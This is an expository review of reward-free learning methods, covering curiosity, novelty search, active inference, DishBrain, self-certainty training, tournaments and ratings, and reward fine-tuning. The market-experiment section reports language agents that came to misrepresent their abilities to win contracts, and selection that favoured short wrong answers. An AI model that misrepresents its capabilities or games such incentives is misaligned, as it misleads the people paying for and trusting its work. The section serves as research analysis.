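Matusch and colleagues conclude that internal drives are more promising than game scores for building agents that behave like people, but their evidence is weak. Their measure of "human similarity" is the share of all images seen by the agent or the human players that appeared in both sets of recordings. It ignores what the players did and in what order. Even in Breakout, the overlap never exceeded 3.5%, partly because the human recordings were far shorter. An agent that sees many different images also has more chances to match a human one, which may explain some of the correlation with input entropy. In Minecraft, the agent that moved at random had the highest input entropy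 and information gain, because turning the camera keeps producing different images, much as a noisy screen does.

*What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* compares people and agents more directly, in an open-ended survival game called Crafter. It found that successful exploration was associated with high entropy and high empowerment in both groups, but with high information gain only in people.

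### Novelty search

Curiosity makes one agent look for new observations during its lifetime. Novelty search applies a similar idea to a whole population of agents. It is an evolutionary method, which repeatedly copies some agents with small random changes and discards others. Such methods usually pick the agents to copy by a fitness function that measures progress toward a goal. Novelty search picks those whose behaviour differs most from what other agents have done:

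$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ describes the agent's behaviour, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. In the corridor, $x$ could be the cell where a run ends. If three earlier robots ended in cells 1, 1 and 2, then with $k=3$ a robot that ends in cell 4 scores 2.67 and one that ends in cell 1 scores 0.33. The robot that ends in cell 4 is more likely to have offspring, some of which may reach cell 5.

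The best-known results are from Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which simulated robots had to find their way through mazes. The usual fitness function was closeness to the exit at the end of a run. In the harder maze, this favoured robots that drove into dead ends near the exit, because the real route first leads away from it. Selection for closeness found a solution in 3 of 40 attempts, and selection for novelty found one in 39. The planners and shallow networks of earlier sections failed in the same way when they relied on straight-line distance.

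Novelty search did so well partly because walls surrounded the maze, so robots that had to end up somewhere new would eventually use up the other places and reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could always find new places outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 attempts, not much better than the 2 of 100 for search based on closeness to the exit. Describing behaviour by the robot's final position also builds in knowledge of the task. If novelty had depended on how often a robot turned its wheels, the population could have become very diverse without getting near the exit.

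### Surprise and the dark room

In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain, agents act to avoid surprise, which seems to be the opposite of curiosity. According to Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, living things can survive only in a limited range of states, so they must avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of their kind. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, so a fish has higher surprise on land than in water.

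An agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. It can calculate an upper limit on it, the variational free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\,\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about the state of the world, and the second term measures how far that belief is from the correct one given the observation. The agent can lower $F$ by improving its belief, which counts as perception, or by acting so that its observations match its expectations.

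The standard objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Cell 1 of the corridor is such a place, because a robot there can push against the left wall forever and observe cell 1 after every move. Suppose the robot starts by expecting all five cells equally, with one count for each, and updates its expectations by adding one count to the cell it observes after each move. Its surprise falls from 1.61 to 0.17 after 20 moves and then approaches zero.

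Friston and colleagues partly accept the objection and compare staying in the dark room to going to bed. They reply that nobody can stay there for long, because the world keeps changing and the body will eventually produce surprising states such as thirst. This reply works for an animal, but not for a robot that never gets thirsty and is in an unchanging corridor.

A stronger reply is that some expectations are built in, and experience can't overwrite them. An animal expects to be warm and fed, so a cold, empty room remains surprising however long the animal stays there. A designer could similarly fix the robot's expectation of being in cell 5, where the charger is, at 96%, and of being in each other cell at 1%. The surprise is then 0.04 at the charger and 4.61 everywhere else, including the corner.

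To choose among possible plans $\pi$, more recent versions of the theory use expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[\,q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{information gained}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big]}_{\text{fit with expectations}}$$

The agent picks the plan with the lowest $G$. The first term favours plans that will teach the agent about the state of the world, so it acts as curiosity. An observation that settles a question with two equally likely answers lowers $G$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the corridor, the robot can see which cell it is in and knows where each move leads, so it has nothing to find out and only the second term matters. If the robot judges a plan by where it ends, the best three-move plan from cell 2 is to go right three times.

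Built-in expectations therefore do rule out the dark room. However, they also do the work that a goal did for the planner, and somebody has to choose them. With equal expectations for all five cells, the robot would have no reason to prefer the charger. (A later section takes up the translation of such expectations into rewards.)

### Driving up a hill without a reward

Friston and colleagues tested the theory on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car must park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up. It has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from rolling back down.

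The researchers first chose the desired state, the car parked on the hilltop. They then built a training world with added forces that carried the car there from any starting point, by way of the opposite slope where necessary. The agent spent 16 trials in this world with its controls switched off. On each trial, a random push moved the car away from the hilltop, the forces brought it back, and the agent learned to predict the motion. The researchers then removed the added forces, stopped the learning and turned on the controls. The agent still expected to move as it had in training, so it steered to do so. The car backed away, built up speed and reached the top, even in a simulated gust of wind.

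The car's behavior depended heavily on how confident the agent was in its expectations. When the researchers lowered this confidence, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest setting hardly resisted gravity.

The agent never received a reward, which supports the paper's claim that reward isn't needed for this kind of control. But the training was a form of demonstration. The researchers found forces that produce a good trajectory, showed the agent the result, and let it reproduce what it had seen. They also gave it the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the constants. The experiment doesn't show that avoiding surprise leads to useful behaviour when nobody has arranged the agent's expectations, and the researchers themselves say that the desired state amounts to an implicit cost function.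 In a later version of the exercise, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives the agent an explicit cost function.

### Cultured neurons and Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on living cells in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew about a million human or mouse neurons on a chip with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of the game Pong, in a system they call DishBrain. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons according to the ball's position. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

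After a hit, all electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, as active inference predicts, they should start hitting the ball more often.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. The average number of hits per rally rose for both human and mouse neurons. It did not rise in three control groups: chips that contained only nutrient fluid, a paddle moved by computer-generated noise, and resting neurons that moved the paddle without information about the ball. Non-neuronal cells didn't improve either. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the neurons' paddle, so extra movement can't explain the result.

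In a second experiment, some cultures received silence instead of stimulation as feedback. Others got no feedback, and the ball just bounced back after a miss. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved during a session. Those that received silence did better than those without feedback, which fits the theory, because for them a miss still led to an unpredictable restart.

The practical effect was small. Cosmos, a science magazine, reported that the neurons hit the ball only slightly more often than they missed it. Human neurons also began below the controls, which makes their improvement look larger. The human neurons' p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned from one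 session to the next.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura points out that the neurons may have responded to some aspect of the signals other than their predictability. The burst after a hit ran at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, whereas the stimulation after a miss ran at 5 per second for four seconds. Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid stimulation is known to strengthen connections between neurons. If that caused the improvement, the burst worked much like an ordinary reward. In either case, the researchers decided what counted as a hit and their equipment signalled hits and misses differently, so an outside evaluation shaped the learning.

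The strongest public criticism concerned the words "intelligent" and "sentient". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), a group of 30 scientists, disputed that the experiment demonstrates either in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. The original paper defines it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker meaning than most readers would give the word. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), called the work robust but unsurprising and the results simple circuit responses.

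### Training a language model on its own confidence

Language models can also learn from an internal signal. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems without telling them whether their answers were correct. The only reward was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal:

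$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o$ is the model's answer with $|o|$ tokens, $o_{<i}$ is the part before token $i$, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, the score is 0 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.51 for 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%, regardless of which token is right.

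The method, called Intuitor, samples seven answers to each problem and compares their self-certainty. Training makes answers with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely, and penalizes moving too far from the original model. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the same algorithm using two other rewards, one for matching the correct answer and one for matching the model's most common answer. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. All training used mathematics problems.

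| Reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on code. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it often produced repetitive text, so most of the gain probably came from learning to write out solutions it could already find, rather than from learning new mathematics from its own confidence.

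*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which reports a similar method, observes that most exploration drives increase entropy, whereas confidence training reduces it. Such training is therefore closer to avoiding surprise than to curiosity. It also has a version of the dark room problem, because a model can reach high confidence by giving the same kind of answer every time, whether or not the answer is right.

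He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its answers, all "sharpen" the model, making its likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in the rest. The correct answer has a majority among seven attempts 71% of the time, so a reward for agreeing with the majority usually favours it. If the model instead gives the wrong answer in 60% of attempts, the same reward usually favours the wrong answer.

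In their experiments, accuracy first rose and then fell with every method of this type they tested. The methods differed in when accuracy collapsed, which depended mainly on the original model rather than the details of the training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a separate team had earlier found that such training at first rivalled training on correct answers but later left models worse than before training. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

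Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial answers to all of them were wrong. He and colleagues therefore recommend the method for brief training on the problems at hand. They also had the model check its answers on problems where checking is easier than solving. The model improved steadily without a collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

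Better use of the confidence signal may also help. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, confirm that confidence can keep rising while accuracy falls. Their method compares self-certainty in several parts of each answer with that of other answers to the same problem. It gives a positive reward only when enough of these comparisons agree, and leaves out some answers and whole groups of answers. They report that models trained this way keep more of their accuracy when training continues. The method still cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently and confidently.

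## Competition and ranking against other agents

A language model that trains on its own confidence keeps its confident mistakes, because nothing outside the model tests its answers. Competition against another program can provide that test, and a developer can use the result without writing a detailed reward function or labeling individual moves as right or wrong.

Some competitive designs need no scores because agents that defeat others or find enough food leave more descendants. Other designs turn match results into ratings, or a ranking into rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning.

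### Selection without a fitness function

The Core is a method for evolving video-game pilots without a fitness function to decide which agents to copy. In *Niching Agents in The Core*, Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026) ran it in Xpilot, an open-source game in which small spaceships fly around a two-dimensional map and shoot at one another. A ship explodes when it touches a wall or any bullet, including its own.

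A string of 960 bits controls each of the 120 pilots. It encodes 12 short lists of instructions, and the ship's situation determines which list runs, for example when a wall or an enemy is close. Each instruction sets whether the ship fires, how likely its engine is to run, and how far it turns toward or away from something. The bits spread by three rules:

1. When one pilot shoots down another, the victim leaves the game for 32 frames.
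2. The victim returns with a crossover, a new string that combines parts of its own bits with parts of the winner's.
3. A winner passes on its bits only if it has survived for at least three seconds.

The program never counts victories. Bits from pilots that shoot well and stay alive just end up in more ships. Random mutations add variety.

Parker and colleagues tested whether pilots would adapt to local terrain. They split the population into four groups of 30, confined each to one quarter of the map, and let them fight for 72 hours. Then they staged battles of 16 against 16. In one set, the local pilots faced pilots that had evolved in the same way but could return anywhere on the map. Parker and colleagues report that the local pilots could beat them.

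In the other set, local pilots faced visitors from a neighbouring quarter. Pilots from the two more open quarters won all four match-ups, two at home and two away, so adaptation to the terrain did not decide these battles. Growing up with fewer obstacles had apparently made them better fighters, which mattered more.

Every opponent in these tests came from The Core, so the tests can't show how good the pilots are by any outside standard, or whether a fitness function or a reward would have produced better ones. The researchers repeated each match-up ten times but apparently ran the evolution only once, so one group may have won because of a lucky mutation.

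*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world in which agents don't need to fight. Its largest version has over a million grid cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with a small neural network. The agents need water, energy and biomass, a material that every body contains. Each action uses some water and energy. An agent that has gathered enough can produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. Agents die of shortages, attacks or old age, and their biomass stays where they fall. The networks don't learn during an agent's life.

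One map has sea on one side and a beach on the other. In a typical run on this map, agents that could sense only their own condition and the resources in their cell kept wandering ashore, failing to find the way back, and dying. This moved the population's biomass onto land, where no agent could use it. After 125,000 steps hardly any agents remained, and the last one died at about step 185,000.

In a similar run, the agents also had a compass. At around 150,000 steps, some of them began walking inland to eat the biomass and returning to the water, a behavior Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived until the run ended at two million. With a compass, mining emerged in every run on maps of at least 256 by 256 cells, but less reliably on smaller ones. On islands and land bridges, where walking straight east or west always leads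 to water, all eight compass populations learned to mine and survived. Around lakes and channels, where no such simple rule works, three of eight died out.

Agents that could also see the cells around them moved less, ate more and formed larger populations. They attacked less often than agents without vision, and about 75% of their attacks killed something. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of predation. But the kill rate doesn't show whether the attackers ate their victims, and agents without vision also sometimes had high kill rates when they crowded together.

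These experiments compare sensors and world sizes and include no agents trained with a reward. They show that survival skills can evolve without a score, but not that evolution produces them faster or more reliably than reinforcement learning would. The skills are also useful only to the agents. To evolve a robot that goes to a charger, someone would have to arrange the world so that robots that reach the charger have more offspring.

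### From match results to ratings

A programmer can also stage matches and select the winners. In tournament selection, the program draws a few agents at random, lets them compete, and copies the best one with small changes. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes a similar experiment that evolves programs to steer simulated vehicles in games of tag. Tag suits competitive selection because how well an agent chases depends on the opponent it is chasing.

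Ratings combine the results of many matches into one number per player. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo developed for chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the score to expect for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score $S_A$ and the expected one:

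$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1400, and $K$ is 20. A's expected score is 0.76. If A wins, it gains 4.8 points. If B wins, A drops by 15.2 points to 1584.8, and B rises by the same amount to 1415.2. If A wins 76% of the games and loses the rest, the gains and losses cancel out, so both ratings stay about the same.

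Ratings can predict the result of a match between players who have never met. Developers of language models use the same idea. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, compare a model's solutions to the same problem in pairs and fit a strength $\beta$ to each one, so that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is Elo's formula on a different scale. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to a difference of 1.15 in $\beta$.

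### When no single score fits

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the player with the higher score always won, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

Using probabilities doesn't help. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is $\beta_A - \beta_B$. Going round the circle gives

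$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + (\beta_B - \beta_C) + (\beta_C - \beta_A) = 0$$

If each player beats the next one 90% of the time, the log-odds of each win are 2.2 and their sum is 6.6, so no choice of strengths reproduces the results. The best fit gives all three players the same strength and predicts 50% for every match. Elo ratings don't separate the players either. If all three start at 1500 and play one round with $K = 20$, A leads with 1510 after beating B, but after the other two games all three are back within a point of 1500.

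A ranking can contain less information than the match results because it leaves out who beats whom. It can also contain less than the agents' rewards. Rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 produce the same ranking as 0.90, 0.11 and 0.10, although the second agent is nearly as good as the first in one case and barely better than the third in the other. Match results can show how each agent does against each opponent, which a single reward per agent can't.

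Circular results also affect what selection produces. Suppose 60% of a population plays strategy A, 30% plays B and 10% plays C. Each round, every strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its average score against the whole population, with half a point for a match against the same strategy.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 6 | 5% | 4% | 91% |
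| 9 | 0.02% | 24% | 76% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 89% | 11% |

At first A does well because it beats B, but its success helps C, which beats A and takes over. B then spreads by beating C. In an unlimited population, A would eventually recover from its low of 0.02%, and the cycle would repeat. In a population of 120, however, 0.02% is less than one agent, so A would go extinct even though selection favoured successful agents in every round. B would then take over for good, despite losing every game against A, the strategy that most of the population played at the start.

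Rankings can't reveal this kind of decline because they compare agents only with their current rivals. In a game with one winner and one loser, the average win rate is 50% whether the population improves or gets worse. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) therefore also tested their agents against a frozen panel of six of the original agents. Their 12 agents used the same language model with different system prompts (standing instructions) and negotiated over how to divide three items. Scores against current rivals decided which agents survived, and the panel was used only to measure progress.

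In one version, the language model was shown sample replies from a successful rival and rewrote an existing prompt to make each new one. Over 40 generations, the average score against the panel rose from 0.66 to 0.74, which was still below the 0.77 scored by the best of the original prompts. The new agents' behaviour had not moved measurably closer to that of the rivals they were supposed to learn from, and Chong and colleagues conclude that the average rose only because selection removed the weaker originals. When the program instead kept the existing prompt and added short rules drawn from the rival's replies, the average reached 0.85.

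The study covers one model and one game. Even the successful version lost variety, since five to ten of the 12 agents were copies of another agent by the end of each run. Testing against a panel of opponents reveals forgetting only if one of those opponents exposes it.

### Self-play

In self-play, an agent is trained by reinforcement learning on games against copies of itself. The reward is typically 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is an ordinary reward signal, but it comes directly from the rules of the game, and nobody has to judge individual moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way.

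An opponent of equal strength also reduces the problem of sparse reward. A beginner rated 800 Elo points below its opponent has an expected score of about 1%, so it learns little from the results. Against a copy of itself, it scores 50% on average, and small improvements show up in the results. The opponent also improves as the agent does.

When an agent trains against itself, a developer still needs outside opponents to measure its progress. The agent can also learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. A common remedy is to keep old versions as opponents, as DeepMind did for its StarCraft player AlphaStar. The agent then keeps practicing against old strategies, but this can't supply strategies that no version has tried.

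### Turning a tournament into rewards

Many tasks for language agents have no winner. A travel plan can be good or bad in many ways, and no program can check it as it would a calculation, so developers often have a second language model score each plan. As the agent improves, its attempts become more similar and their scores crowd together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* that when the judging model scored the same attempts repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different attempts. The usual training method divides by the spread of the scores, which amplifies small random differences.

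In ArenaRL, the agent produces several plans for the same request, and a judge compares them in pairs, considering their reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, because language models often favour the answer they read first.

To save comparisons, the program first compares every attempt with one that the agent produced without random variation. It uses the results to seed a knockout tournament so that the strongest attempts don't meet early. For 16 attempts, this takes 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. In tests with groups of eight, the knockout format led to nearly the same performance as comparing every pair (32.5% against 32.9%).

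The program then converts the ranking into rewards. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, a successor to ArenaRL, use the same formula:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{Rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best of the $N$ attempts has rank 0. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives the advantage, the number that tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage an attempt. For four attempts, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37:

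| Place | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Second | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Third | 2 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

These numbers are the same whether all four travel plans are excellent or all four are useless, so the agent always receives a signal, even when no attempt succeeds. But training discourages the fourth plan even if it is nearly as good as the first. If the judge can't tell the plans apart, the rewards are random.

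ArenaRL did far better than training on separate scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on travel planning and on research tasks that require searching the web. At test time, judges compared its answers with reference answers from stronger commercial models. The table shows how often the trained model's answer won, leaving out ties and, for research, cases in which the model produced no valid answer.

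| Training | Travel: wins | Research: wins | Research: valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Separate scores (GRPO) | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Separate scores (GSPO) | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| Tournament (ArenaRL) | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

GRPO's 25.2% win rate is based on only 17 valid answers to the 100 research tasks. The large difference in valid answers probably matters more to a user than the difference in win rates. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the judge in ArenaRL evaluated the whole process, while in the other two methods it scored only the final answer.

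One of the two test judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training, so ArenaRL may partly have learned Qwen3-Max's preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that the model judges' verdicts matched people's in 73.9% of cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

*ArenaFlow* provides better evidence on both points. It includes Pref-GRPO, which also compares attempts in pairs but uses only the final answers. Pref-GRPO won 32.2% of the travel comparisons, so comparing answers in pairs seems to account for much of the improvement over separate scores. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also trained ArenaFlow's model with GPT-5 as the judge, then tested it with Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. It won 56.8%, slightly more than the 55.4% it reached with Qwen3-Max as the training judge. The gains therefore don't depend on using the same judge for training and testing, though different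 language models may share some preferences.

The new paper's own run of ArenaRL, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, scored lower than the original, with 35.9% on travel and 54.7% on research. ArenaFlow reached 55.4% and 69.1%. Its judge picks a winner and also marks the steps that decided the comparison, which then receive extra credit. If the winning plan in the table won mainly because it checked the train times, that step could have an advantage of 2.68 instead of 1.34. The judge also writes down useful strategies, which the agent can look up in later tasks. Removing these notes lowered the travel score to 41.2%, and removing the extra credit lowered it to 48.6%.

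Tournaments can also help where a program can check the answers. *Reasoning Arena* uses the program's check as the reward when some solutions to a problem are right and others are wrong. If all are right or all are wrong, a judge compares their reasoning instead. Zhou and colleagues report that this raised performance in mathematics and programming by an average of 7.6% over training with the check alone, and made training 27% to 41% faster. When every solution is wrong, however, the reward goes to the wrong solution with the most convincing reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is a step toward a correct solution.

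### Competition selects what wins

An agent can also win in ways that nobody wanted. When a language model judges the contest, a longer answer may win because the judge is biased toward length. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

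Their own experiment shows that no agent has to look for such a strategy. They created populations of 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to solve a problem such as $(60494 \times 65125) - (15306 \times 43936)$. Each agent started with a balance of 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

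One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored errors but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. A third version had no payments, and each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents and randomly chose which prompts to copy. The table gives each version's averages over ten runs for the first and last rounds.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
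|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told the payment rules, so no individual agent could learn or scheme. Only the mix of prompts changed. With fines, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check. With a charge for tokens, they contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Language models do arithmetic much better when they write out the steps, so selecting for short answers also favored wrong answers.

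In the market with fines, an agent must answer at least 80% of questions correctly to break even. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that writes 443 tokens per answer loses 343 units a round and goes bankrupt in its third round, however accurate it is. One that writes 160 tokens per answer also loses money but lasts until its seventeenth round, so it has far more time to leave copies.

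Accuracy also rose under random replacement, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate, though with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Selection may therefore not fully explain the 94%, but the fall to 10% went against this trend and is clearly an effect of selection. The experiment covers only one model and one type of problem. Pilgrim and colleagues also acknowledge that it resembles "an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function", since the balances act as scores even though the agents never see them.

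Competition produces a useful skill only if agents need that skill to win. A chess program can't keep beating strong opponents without playing good chess, so its results are a good test of the skill its developers want. In the market that charged for tokens, a wrong answer earned as much as a right one, so agents could win without answering correctly. Real services often charge for every token too, and their customers can't always check the answers.

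## What reward adds to systems first trained without it

Researchers can measure what reward adds by taking a system trained without it, training it further with a reward, and comparing the two versions. The language agents that had learned from their own detours improved again this way. But this comparison can overstate the reward's effect, because the later version has also had more computation, more data and often practice in the test environment. A fair control would get the same additional training without the reward, and few experiments include one.

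### Minecraft and StarCraft

*Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large comparison made at OpenAI. Its agent, VPT, plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, then used it to fill in the missing actions in 70,000 hours of online video. A policy cloned from these videos could chop down trees and build a crafting table. After further cloning on recordings of the early game, it could also make stone tools.

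OpenAI then added a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes to make. The table shows how often the rewarded agent, and people with the same goal, obtained three of the items within ten minutes.

| Item | VPT after reinforcement learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

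A network that started from random settings achieved almost nothing with the same reward, because random key presses earned it too rarely. Training therefore had to start from the cloned policy. OpenAI also penalised the agent for moving too far from that policy, because otherwise it forgot skills it would need later.

DeepMind's AlphaStar went through similar stages in the strategy game StarCraft II, as Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). An agent trained to imitate the play in 971,000 human games reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained agents for 44 days by rewarding them for winning against current and former versions of one another. Their final ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the game's three races, above 99.8% of ranked players.

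The human games still mattered in the second stage. DeepMind gave agents extra reward for following strategies from those games and kept them close to the copied policy. An agent trained without any human data performed well below one that only copied the games. Nobody trained a copying agent for 44 more days, but copying the same games for longer seems unlikely to have lifted it so far above the people who played them.

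### Robots that practise

Robot demonstrations are expensive, and small errors compound, so reward could be especially useful in robotics. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that receives camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Then the robots practised particular tasks, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

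The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. A quick success therefore has a higher return than a slow one, a difference that plain behaviour cloning ignores.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from any point in an attempt. The program uses it to calculate the advantage of each action, which compares what happened with what the network expected:

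$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} r_{t+i} + V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 60 more steps to make coffee. The robot grips the filter holder badly, and two steps later the network predicts 90 more. The grip's advantage is $-2 - 90 + 60 = -32$, even if the robot doesn't fail until it tries to insert the holder. The program then labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the policy on all the actions with the label as an input. In use, the policy always receives the "positive" label. This resembles conditioning the policy on a high return, but luck has less influence because the value function averages over outcomes.

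| Task | Time limit | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Twice as many successes per hour |

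Much of the improvement must have come from speed. If every attempt took the same time, raising the success rate from 80% to 90% would increase successes per hour by only an eighth. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. Physical Intelligence's web announcement, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), claims that practice more than doubled the espresso success rate. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because a rise from below 50% to above 90% would have cut the failure rate at least fivefold.

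The version before practice had already been trained on demonstrations using the value function and the advantage labels, rather than by imitation alone, so the comparison shows the benefit of practice with a reward more than the benefit of reward itself. Human operators also corrected some of the box attempts, though the T-shirt robots practised without corrections. The closest thing to a control is advantage-weighted regression, which copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. Trained on the same attempts, it reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked much more slowly.

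*RL Token* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison on four tasks that need great precision, such as placing an electric screwdriver on a screw 3 millimetres wide. The researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.6}$, the supervised version of the model, on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small added network learned to adjust the model's proposed movements, while a person marked success or failure. After 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, success on the whole task improved by 40% for the screwdriver and 60% for threading a zip tie.

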